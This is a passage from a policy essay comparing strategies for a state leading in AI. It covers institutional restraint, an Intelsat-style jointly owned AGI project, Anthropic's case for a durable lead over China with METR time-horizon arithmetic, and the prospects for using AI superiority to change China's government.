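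Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders let a united Germany join NATO in 1990 with so little resistance because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit their weakness. Institutions may have helped, but the Soviet Union was also running out of money, received billions of marks from West Germany, and kept thousands of nuclear weapons. Many Russians came to regret the decision when NATO expanded eastwards, so China's leaders are unlikely to see it as a model.

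### What would be different for an AI leader

In 1945 the United States occupied Japan and part of Germany, rewrote the rules after the war had destroyed the old order, and dealt with allies that badly needed its help. A state that gained a decisive advantage over China through AI would not have defeated it in a war, and China would still have its government, its army and its own network of partners.

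The habits and interest groups that Jervis describes take decades to form. If AI research accelerated so much that a lead became decisive in a year or two, an organisation founded that year would not have time to develop them. It could constrain the leader only if it were part of how the leader already built and ran its AI.

The largest difference is that a state whose AI keeps improving faster than everyone else's might expect its advantage to last indefinitely. In the earlier example, the victor could dominate for 10 years, and restraint was worth 80 units more than domination. If it could dominate for 20 years, the two choices would be equally good. If it could dominate for all 40, domination would bring in 400 units and restraint only 240. Ikenberry saw this limit to his theory in 2005. He wrote that the United States would have an incentive to reduce its commitment to shared rules only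 if its officials believed that their unrivalled position would "last forever".

The leader might also stop needing other people's consent. After 1945 the United States wanted European soldiers, factories and voters on its side against the Soviet Union. A state with millions of AI workers and robot factories could replace much of what allies now provide. Its position towards the whole world would then resemble that of the United States in East Asia, where it needed less from its partners than it did in Europe.

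This has not happened yet. The United States still depends on Taiwan for its best chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, so those countries can ask for something in return. Their bargaining power will shrink as chip production moves to America, so they have reason to seek binding arrangements soon.

Openness is also harder to maintain in AI. Foreign governments can follow a debate about tariffs, but they can't see inside AI laboratories, and better protection against theft would let them learn even less.

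### Intelsat

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a case in which a leading state shared a technology it could have kept to itself. Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States was far ahead in this field in the early 1960s, and Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962. Two years later, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to own the system together through Intelsat.

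COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed. Washington still chose a joint project, mainly because it wanted to win over developing countries in its contest with Moscow, and imposing its own system would have undermined that aim. It also needed other governments to build ground stations or allow them on their territory.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which increased the American share. Forethought gives that share as 60.1 percent, but 61 percent fits better with the guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent that it also reports. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent of the votes in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. An American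 share of 61 percent could therefore fall only to 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent.

Fourteen kinds of important decision required a simple majority plus another 12.5 percent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support. For a few of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

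The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. The United States had to call a conference in 1969 to negotiate a permanent one, and everyone expected its technological lead to be smaller by then. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, reduced American control considerably.

| | Intelsat from 1964 | Intelsat from 1973 | Forethought's AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|
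| American votes | About 61 percent, with a minimum of 50.5 | At most 40 percent, however much it used the system | 52 percent |
| Who manages or does the work | COMSAT manages; other companies build | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff | One or more AI companies under contract |
| Separate systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure | Members stop training frontier models outside the project |

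This is close to what Ikenberry's theory predicts. The United States expected to lose ground, so it gave up later influence in return for quick agreement and control over the early choices. The most important early choice was to use satellites in high orbits that stay above one point on the Earth. These satellites needed cheaper ground stations than the lower ones that the telephone company AT&T preferred, so poorer countries could use them. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

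Intelsat's voting rules covered only part of America's power over satellites, because the United States also controlled the rockets. When France and West Germany wanted the United States to launch their Symphonie satellite in the early 1970s, Washington insisted that they not use the satellite commercially. That helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane. The American armed forces also kept separate satellites, so Intelsat never shared the most sensitive part of the technology.

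### A jointly owned AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a draft design based on the precedent. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52 percent and the other eight together 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. Companies and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent.

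With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could decide most questions alone. Major ones, such as the goals built into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders. The United States would be about 15 points short of two-thirds, so it would need almost all the other founders or some of the later members. Companies would not get votes, however. If they bought the whole 23 percent and only countries' shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise to 52/77, or 68 percent. Four of the other founders could still block a major decision, but only because of the six-founder rule.

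Forethought recognises that voting rules alone would not stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI had been built. Its plan would therefore put half the data centres abroad and give the leaders of all the founding members access to switches that could shut the centres down. Each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it.

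These measures would do more to restrain a leader than anything in NATO, because they would take effect at the moment of decision. But they have weaknesses. Engineers have to unlock a model to run it, at least inside the chips, and half of those chips would be on American soil, where one stolen copy might be enough to escape these controls. A government could also use its switch as leverage in an unrelated dispute, as it could with the chips that Patell and Guest would keep abroad. And sharing the work among nine countries gives spies more places to look. A reader of Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multinational project might be unable to prevent the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the idea undesirable.

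Joining would let the United States share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips, while keeping a majority of the votes. But as with Intelsat, the first agreement would be temporary, and the members would replace it by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first. The Europeans had grown stronger by the time Intelsat's terms came up for renewal in 1969. Five years after AGI, the United States might instead need its partners much less than when it signed. Forethought accepts that a leader expecting to gain strength may be less willing to make this trade. The smaller founders would do better to insist on permanent terms from the start.

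China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. If China only stopped training frontier models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. China would own a little under 1 percent of the project if every eligible country took part, because half of the 10 percent set aside would be divided equally among countries and half by population. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board, so China would have to invest to get a seat. If it refused the arrangement, members would cut it off from trade in AI.

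The project might be more threatening to China than an American one. A separate essay, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, points out that other countries could check a single leading state by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. Such threats would be less likely to work against a group that was stronger and included the whole chip supply chain. The project would bind the United States to its allies while making the alliance harder for China to resist, much as NATO did with the Soviet Union.

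A founder's seat would protect China much more, because China would have access to the shutdown switches and hold part of the locked model. Forethought doesn't propose one because it assumes the United States would refuse.

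## Keeping the lead indefinitely

A state that leads in AI can also try to stay ahead without bargaining with its rivals. China would not have to accept a lower rank or trust an American promise, and the United States would not have to share control. Much of this policy already exists. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, investors keep funding more, the US government restricts chip sales to China, and the laboratories guard their methods. But rivals can erode the lead by copying or stealing the leader's technology or inventing their own, so the leader has to keep renewing it.

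### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

The fullest recent argument for this approach is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The paper describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, Washington has tightened its controls, and China gets each new American capability only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left gaps in the controls or loosened them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by using them more widely in its economy and armed forces.

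Anthropic proposes three sets of measures to bring about the first version. The government would act against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and would spend more on enforcement. It would punish distillation, perhaps after Congress has made clear that the practice is illegal, and help American laboratories share information about it. It would also promote exports of American AI so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers abroad.

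Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to lead to an advantage in methods. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better ways to train models, and those models increasingly help build their successors. Anthropic also argues that companies in a close race feel more pressure to skip safety tests, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

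The paper calls the competition "an ongoing contest for advantage" and rejects the idea that it has a finish line. Anthropic describes the lead it wants as "near-term" but names no date or event after which the United States could stop defending it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in all three sets of measures, which would bring it customers or hold back its competitors.

Its best evidence that a lead of months is useful comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used those flaws before anyone repaired them. The advantage ends once the rival has a similar model, but the flaws already repaired stay fixed.

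### The arithmetic of a lead

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

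If the length of the tasks that AI models can do doubles every 3.6 months, a state with a lead of m months has models that can do tasks 2^(m/3.6) times as long as those its rival's models can do.

| Lead | Doublings | Ratio of task lengths | Rival's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | About 3 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | About 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 | 16 minutes |

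Despite the hundredfold ratio, a rival that improves at the same rate as the leader still reaches the leader's present level after exactly 24 months. A lead that stays constant in months can also grow in hours. If the rival stays six months behind, the gap will grow tenfold in a year, from 18.5 hours to 186, as the leader's horizon reaches 272 hours and the rival's reaches 86.

These ratios depend heavily on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Even with an error of only 10 percent in the doubling time, the ratio for a 24-month lead could be anywhere from about 67 to 170.

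Progress on ordinary work may also be slower than progress on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. For an 80 percent chance of success, one extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations. If the horizon for such work doubled every year, a 24-month lead would mean tasks four times as long, rather than a hundred times.

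METR found that AI does better at work a computer can check than at work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The checkable tasks may still matter a great deal to a state in a conflict. A network break-in either works or fails, so hacking is much closer to METR's tasks than diplomacy or military planning is.

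### Why longer tasks do not mean more national power

A time horizon measures what one copy of a model can do. A state's power also depends on how many copies it can run and how well its companies, ministries and armed forces use them. A model that can plan a year of engineering work will not give a navy more ships if the shipyards are already full.

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, the George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding centres his reply to Anthropic on how slowly new technologies spread. Anthropic claims that a government can field a new military capability in weeks. Ding's research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to spread through economies. Electricity changed armed forces just as slowly, and did so through communications, transport and logistics more than through new weapons.

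A state that builds a model first can still be second to put it to use. Suppose the United States builds one a year before China, but its armed forces take five years to adopt it and China's take three. China will have it in use a year earlier. Ding doubts that China would adopt faster. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China combines civilian and military technology less efficiently than the United States. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, believe China's armed forces would adopt AI faster, because Beijing can order companies to work with its military while the Pentagon buys slowly. Cloud computing is reasonable evidence of how quickly China would adopt AI in office software, but its lead in industrial robots may be a better guide to adoption in factories and weapons.

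Ding also mocks the idea of a brief, decisive window. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that he expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic now expects it in 2028. One reader objected that Ding doesn't take seriously the chance of very fast improvement, and the results METR published in November strengthen the objection. Ding's argument about adoption doesn't depend on when transformative AI arrives, but it would be weaker if AI systems could reorganise a company or an army themselves. He points out that even a three-person team at OpenAI that had AI write all its code spent its Fridays, for a time, cleaning up bad output.

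Colin Kahl, who directs an international studies institute at Stanford, made a different forecast in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), published four months before Anthropic's paper. He expects neither country to win. The United States would lead in the best models and the services built on them, while China would lead in cheaper "good enough" AI abroad and in putting AI into factories, robots and infrastructure. He calls this "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" and thinks an advantage in one of these areas does not automatically carry over to the others.

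Anthropic partly agrees. It lists domestic adoption and worldwide distribution as separate fronts in the competition, and says China could do well enough on both to make up for weaker models. But it considers models the most important front because it expects better ones to speed up research on chips, medicines and materials. If they do, the leader's advantage in models could gradually give it an advantage in Kahl's other areas. If the leader has to build factories and train workers before it can gain that advantage, Kahl's divided world is more likely.

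### When a lead would grow

For a lead to grow, the rival has to progress more slowly than the leader. Suppose China is now seven months behind the United States, its average lag since 2023. A 12-month lead two years from now, the lower end of Anthropic's range, would mean that China had reached the level the United States will reach one year from now. China would have made 19 months of American progress in 24 months, or about 80 percent of the American pace. A 24-month lead, the upper end of the range, would mean that China had only reached today's American level. It would have made seven months of American progress in 24 months, or less than 30 percent of the American pace.

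Computing power alone will not produce such a slowdown if both countries increase it at the same rate. Kahl puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 percent and the Chinese share at around 10, a ratio of seven to one. Suppose both countries multiply the computing power behind their best models by five each year. China would then reach each American level about 14 months after the United States did. If the ratio doubled every year instead, that delay would grow by about five months a year.

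Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that suggests the advantage is growing in this way. Under those plans, Huawei's AI chips would provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The figures suggest that China's own chip industry is falling further behind, but they don't show the ratio between the two countries, because they leave out other Chinese chipmakers and Nvidia sells chips all over the world. China still can't make enough high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, or buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

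Controls may change this over a longer period. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* says they push Beijing towards a fully self-reliant chip industry and more efficient use of the chips it has. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls and has still made little progress. Ding's point about timing matters more here. If AI decides the balance of power within two years, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in ten would be too late to matter. But a leader that wants to stay ahead indefinitely must still be ahead in ten years, and by then its controls may have created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Chips may also stop being the main limit on AI. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, warns that China might then do better because it has more electricity and manufacturing.

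AI that speeds up AI research could widen the lead much faster. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI probably drove much of the speedup, though it had no decisive proof. If all the leading American laboratories sped up in this way and China's did not, a seven-month lead would grow to about 18 months in two years.

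Chinese laboratories may get the same help from AI in their research a little later. If every laboratory speeds up once its models reach a certain level, China will speed up seven months after the United States, and the lead will still be seven months. It will grow only if the leader's speed depends on something China can't get, such as enough chips to run thousands of AI researchers at once. Chinese laboratories can also already use American models in their research. The evidence so far suggests a roughly constant lead, because American companies have not pulled steadily further ahead since 2023 despite their large advantage in chips.

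### Closing the leaks

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have kept up partly by getting around American controls, and that the American lead would grow if Washington prevented this. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them.

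Ding questions how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation and cites a warning that Anthropic's broad language could lead to rules that hurt American developers. The record can't settle the matter, because there has been no long period when China had neither American chips nor American models to learn from.

New American rules may soon provide a test. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rules are meant to stop companies from getting round existing limits by renting chips in other countries (BIS 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster 2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed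 and numerical precision. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Laboratories train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so any serious attempt to train one would exceed the threshold.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule can't yet have affected any model's training. Chinese companies might get around the rule by spreading their work over several small, unconnected data centres, or by renting through firms based elsewhere. Washington could also grant licences freely, as it relented on the H200. But Moonshot's forecast of slower releases suggests that losing rented chips would hurt Chinese companies. If the American lead grows well beyond nine months in 2027, Anthropic's explanation will look much stronger.

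The flow of chips is the easiest of these leaks to stop, because a rival needs a steady supply of large, expensive machines. A training method can leak in a single conversation, and nobody can withdraw it once it is published. The leader can stop most distillation by keeping its best models off the market, but sales of those models help pay for its chips.

Secrecy also makes research harder to check. When METR examined Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't verify a finding that matters to every government, which Naam calls irresponsible.

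The leader must also keep paying for all this. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt argued in October that a great power may manage only two of three things: technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare. According to Huxiu's summary of their essay, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the United States spent about $881 billion on interest in 2024, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. Private investors pay for most American AI, which reduces the burden on the government's budget but makes the lead depend on their willingness to wait for returns. China relies more on state banks and has debts of its own, so either country could run short of money first.

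### What it costs to stay ahead

The government would have to keep enforcing its chip controls for as long as it wanted to keep the lead. Washington has already had to redraw its limits on chip sales and extend them to rented chips, and each new generation of chips will require new thresholds. Every later president would have to keep the controls in place despite trade disputes and lobbying by chipmakers, while China could use a single lapse to fill its data centres. The American atomic monopoly lasted only four years, even though the United States had far fewer secrets and sites to guard.

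A permanent lead would also do less for safety than Anthropic hopes. A large lead lets a laboratory pause to test a dangerous model, but if China advances at 80 percent of the American pace, the United States needs 30 months to regain the ground it loses in a six-month pause. Officials who have promised to preserve the lead will find reasons not to pause. Even a two-year lead over China would not relieve the competitive pressure between American laboratories, and in Anthropic's own favourable scenario a small number of them share the frontier.

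Ding doubts that a large national lead is necessarily safer. He cites a model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors make the outcome more dangerous when skill matters little, but can make it safer when skill matters more. The model is too simple to settle the question for the United States and China. Parts of Anthropic's case hold up well, though. Chinese laboratories publish much less about safety, and as of 2025 only three of 13 leading ones had released any test results. When tested with one common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is a good reason to want American models in front, but better Chinese safeguards alone would weaken it.

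The controls also burden allies and neutral countries. Partners and allies joined the industry in protesting against Biden's short-lived limits on worldwide chip sales. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might end up in China. Qualifying American-owned companies in those countries are exempt, so a Malaysian company may have to wait for permission when an American-owned competitor there does not.

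Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. Some governments are responding by building their own AI. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* reports that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates plan to invest over £100 billion in AI. Such projects still depend on American chips, but they make it easier for a country to refuse either superpower. The United States needs these countries' help to enforce its controls, so enforcement becomes harder with each country that gains this freedom.

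Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over China, including on safety. But China would most want access to chips in return, and granting it would shrink the lead. So a government determined to stay ahead could threaten to tighten its chip controls but could never offer to lift them. Ding adds that tighter controls would make cooperation harder, especially if governments come to rely on features built into chips to verify compliance with agreements.

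Anthropic gives no example of safety talks that succeeded because one side was far ahead. The United States and China agreed to a regular AI dialogue in September 2026, when the lead was only months. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, criticises people who believe talks will work only when China is desperate, and argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust. Such cooperation is easier on small, practical steps, such as warning each other about accidents, than on limits to AI itself.

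This strategy offers Beijing no way to end the pressure. If China closed a smuggling route or improved its safety tests, the United States would still want to be ahead the following year. Chinese officials would therefore have strong reason to keep building their own chips, look for weak points in the controls and, if the lead seemed about to become too large to close, consider sabotage. Anthropic objects to the Communist Party having the best AI, and no change in the Party's behavior would remove that objection, which is why some advocates of a long lead hope to wait until China has a different government.

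## Using superiority to change a rival's government

According to one argument, the United States could stop trying to maintain permanent superiority over China if China became a democracy. Few American officials openly call for a change of government in Beijing, and the Pentagon disclaimed that goal in its January 2026 strategy. But some advocates of an AI lead expect superiority to transform rival governments over time, without an invasion.

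### Amodei's "eternal 1991"

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes that his coalition's superiority in AI could lead to an "eternal 1991", which he describes as "a world where democracies have the upper hand and Fukuyama's dreams are realized". The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Two years earlier, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama had suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of government.

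Besides discussing power between countries, Amodei gives reasons to expect autocracies to change from within. Healthier and better-educated people tend to want more say in how their country is run. Democracies could also use their better AI to open channels of information that dictators can't block. He argues that repressive governments survive partly because citizens who dislike them don't know how many others feel the same. An AI with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, could help them find out and organise. Amodei thinks the democracies probably wouldn't need their own propaganda. He also says the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

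In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) supports the plan and describes its steps. The democracies would first gain a monopoly on the most powerful AI and offer to share its benefits with China if it stopped its aggression against its neighbours. They would then use the AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that citizens could learn about democracy and build a movement strong enough to win reforms.

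Amodei goes further in a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wants AI to help democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He says a coalition that dominated AI could also contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. He raises the stronger possibility that people can't accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution.

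He also wants limits on how democracies use AI. They should use it for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He thinks autonomous weapons and AI strategic advice have legitimate uses but need strict oversight, because a handful of people might otherwise control a drone army. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he considers the same tools legitimate against autocracies. That goes somewhat beyond the essay, in which he asks for an international taboo on mass propaganda by powerful AI. He doesn't say what the intelligence services may do inside China, which could be anything from helping a dissident publish to wrecking police databases.

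### From Kennan to "victory" over China

The hope that a stronger West could outlast a rival's political system is almost 80 years old. The American diplomat George Kennan (1947) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Soviet leaders had no timetable and would retreat from superior force, so the United States should patiently block them wherever they tried to expand. He thought a movement that promised its followers victory could not face frustration forever. The Soviet Union also had an exhausted population, a lopsided economy and no settled way to hand over power. Its only change of leader so far had taken 12 years to complete and cost millions of lives. He expected these strains together to lead to "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

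Kennan gave broadcasts and other information a modest role. He put more weight on whether the United States appeared to be solving its own problems, and he warned against threats that Moscow could not yield to without humiliation. According to the introduction to an excerpt from his *American Diplomacy*, he had in mind political measures such as the Marshall Plan and regretted that readers thought he meant military ones.

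Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, revived the idea in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). They wanted the United States to win the competition with China instead of managing it. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* quotes a definition of winning in which China's rulers give up trying to prevail over the United States and its friends, and the Chinese people find inspiration to explore government without repression. Pottinger and Gallagher said they were not calling for subversion or forcible regime change, but they also wrote of a China "free from communist dictatorship", an outcome the Party seems unlikely to survive.

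In Doshi, Weiss and colleagues' *What Does America Want From China?*, several former officials and scholars responded to calls for ending Communist rule in China. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China in Biden's White House, argued that openly pursuing this goal would make the rivalry a matter of survival for China's leaders and give them little reason for restraint. Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg wrote that American pressure is as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it. Paul Heer, a former intelligence officer, doubted that America's allies would adopt the goal.

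Pottinger and Gallagher replied that communist dictatorships become more aggressive when they feel comfortable and less so when they are failing. They also argued that China is not too strong for the strategy, noting that the CIA put the Soviet economy at 57 percent of the American one in the 1970s and that China's is now about 65 percent. But measured by purchasing power, China's economy has been bigger than America's for about ten years, while the Soviet economy never came close. China also trades with nearly every country, which the Soviet Union did not.

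A state can contain a rival without expecting to change it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Charting the End State for US Strategy Toward China* (2025) recommends containment because American policy "cannot change China's behavior or ambitions". An AI lead would have to accomplish much less to contain a rival than to change its government, but containment would not end the competition.

### What brought down the Soviet Union

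Kennan asked his readers to imagine 10 to 15 years of successful containment, but the Soviet Union lasted another 44 years. During that time he was too optimistic at least once, in *Americans and Russians*, where he took changes in Moscow as the start of the mellowing of Soviet power while the Iron Curtain was still in place.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in 1994 that Ronald Reagan's military build-up did not bankrupt the Soviet Union. They cited revised CIA estimates that Soviet military spending stayed roughly constant through the 1980s. But Moscow was already spending a crippling share of its income on weapons, in large part because of American power.

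Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make a better case that a technological lead matters. They argue that the Soviet economy fell behind partly because it was cut off from the networks of companies through which Western countries developed new technology. By the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders could see that they would fall further behind without reform. In 1986, the price of oil, the country's main export, roughly halved.

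These pressures explain why Mikhail Gorbachev wanted reform, but not why reform ended in collapse. He loosened censorship, allowed competitive elections in 1989 and refused to use the army to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe. Nationalists in the Soviet republics used the new freedoms to demand independence. The historian Vladislav Zubok blames the collapse mostly on Gorbachev's decisions. By then the United States was not trying to break up the country, and in August 1991 George H. W. Bush told the Ukrainian parliament that Americans would not support "suicidal nationalism".

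China is the most useful comparison with the Soviet Union. In 1989 it was much poorer and faced huge protests in its capital, but its leaders sent in the army and stayed in power. The communist governments of Cuba, Vietnam and North Korea also survived, although all three lost their Soviet aid. Pressure seems to have brought down the Soviet Union only because its leader was willing to loosen control. ChinaTalk quotes Xi as saying of the Soviet party's end that "nobody was a real man" and "nobody came out to resist".

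The Soviet collapse also did not produce a lasting friend, since, as Doshi points out, communist Russia eventually gave way to Vladimir Putin's. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* questions whether an autocracy must be a danger abroad, since autocracy describes how a country treats its own people. The magazine is too generous to China, which has used force and threats against its neighbours at sea. Democracies have also rarely fought each other, so a stable Chinese democracy would probably be less dangerous to the United States. The transition to democracy is risky, however. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries becoming democracies were more likely to go to war than countries whose systems were not changing, though other scholars dispute the result.

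### Prosperity and information

Advocates disagree about whether Chinese people should become richer or poorer. Amodei expects better lives to encourage democracy, while Pottinger and Gallagher hope economic trouble will weaken the Party. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that rich democracies hardly ever collapse, but that growing richer does not by itself make dictatorships more likely to become democracies. Carles Boix and Susan Stokes later included earlier periods and found that growing richer did have some effect. Amodei notes that American policymakers once expected trade and wealth to liberalise China, and that this "very much didn't happen".

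The evidence on information is mixed but more encouraging for Amodei. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass censorship and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered the tools never used them, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. But when the researchers also ran quizzes that rewarded students for reading foreign news, many kept reading after the rewards ended. These students became more critical of the government and more pessimistic about China's economy. However, they passed little of what they learned to their roommates, and Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people had uncensored access.

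Most East Germans could watch West German television, but those around Dresden could not, which created a natural experiment. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used surveys from the late 1980s to compare the two groups and found that viewers were more satisfied with the communist government. The viewers had mostly watched for entertainment, which made life under the government easier to bear. A later study co-written by Kern found no sign that West German television helped the 1989 protests spread.

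Amodei's point about citizens who don't know each other's views has better support. In surveys that ask directly, more than 90 percent of Chinese respondents say they support the Party. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick instead showed people a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal their view of any single statement. By comparing answers to lists with and without a statement about the Party, they estimated support for the Party at between 50 and 70 percent. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors often leave criticism of the government online but delete posts that could bring people onto the streets. The Party seems to worry about citizens acting together, which is what Amodei hopes to make possible.

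Like the quizzes, an AI assistant might raise a subject that a student would never have looked up. It could also suggest what to do next, which television couldn't. But people in China would need a way to reach it, and the government controls the networks and can inspect phones. North (2025), commenting on extracts from Amodei's essay, sees "no obvious mechanism" by which Western AI could get past this. Satellites and hacking might eventually provide one, but hacking Chinese networks would be an attack, and Beijing would treat it as one.

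### Isolation and sanctions

Amodei's coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they accepted its terms. The nearest evidence on whether this would work comes from economic sanctions. Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues examined 204 cases between 1914 and 2000 and judged that sanctions contributed to success in 34 percent of them. In the 80 cases that aimed to change a government or bring democracy, the figure was 31 percent. Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40 successes in an earlier version of the data, mostly because he thought force or other causes explained the rest.

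The effect of sanctions depends heavily on the type of government. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions against authoritarian rulers between 1960 and 1997 made those with highly personal power more likely to fall, because such rulers depend on outside money to pay their supporters. Sanctions had little effect on the survival of leaders in single-party states, which can raise taxes and spend more on rewards and repression. China is a single-party state, although Xi has gathered more personal power than any leader since Mao Zedong.

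Isolation may also cut off the contacts that the other routes depend on. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way followed 35 governments that held real but unfair elections after the Cold War, and found that those with dense economic, social and media ties to the West usually became democracies. China allows no such elections, so the comparison is loose. But a policy that keeps Chinese students, companies and tourists away would prevent them from seeing the society they are meant to admire.

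Isolation would also require a very long lead. Suppose a government has a 2 percent chance of falling in any year, and outside pressure doubles that to 4 percent. Over a two-year lead, its chance of falling would rise from about 4 percent to about 8 percent. The pressure would have to last 17 years for the government to have an even chance of falling.

### Subversion and imposed governments

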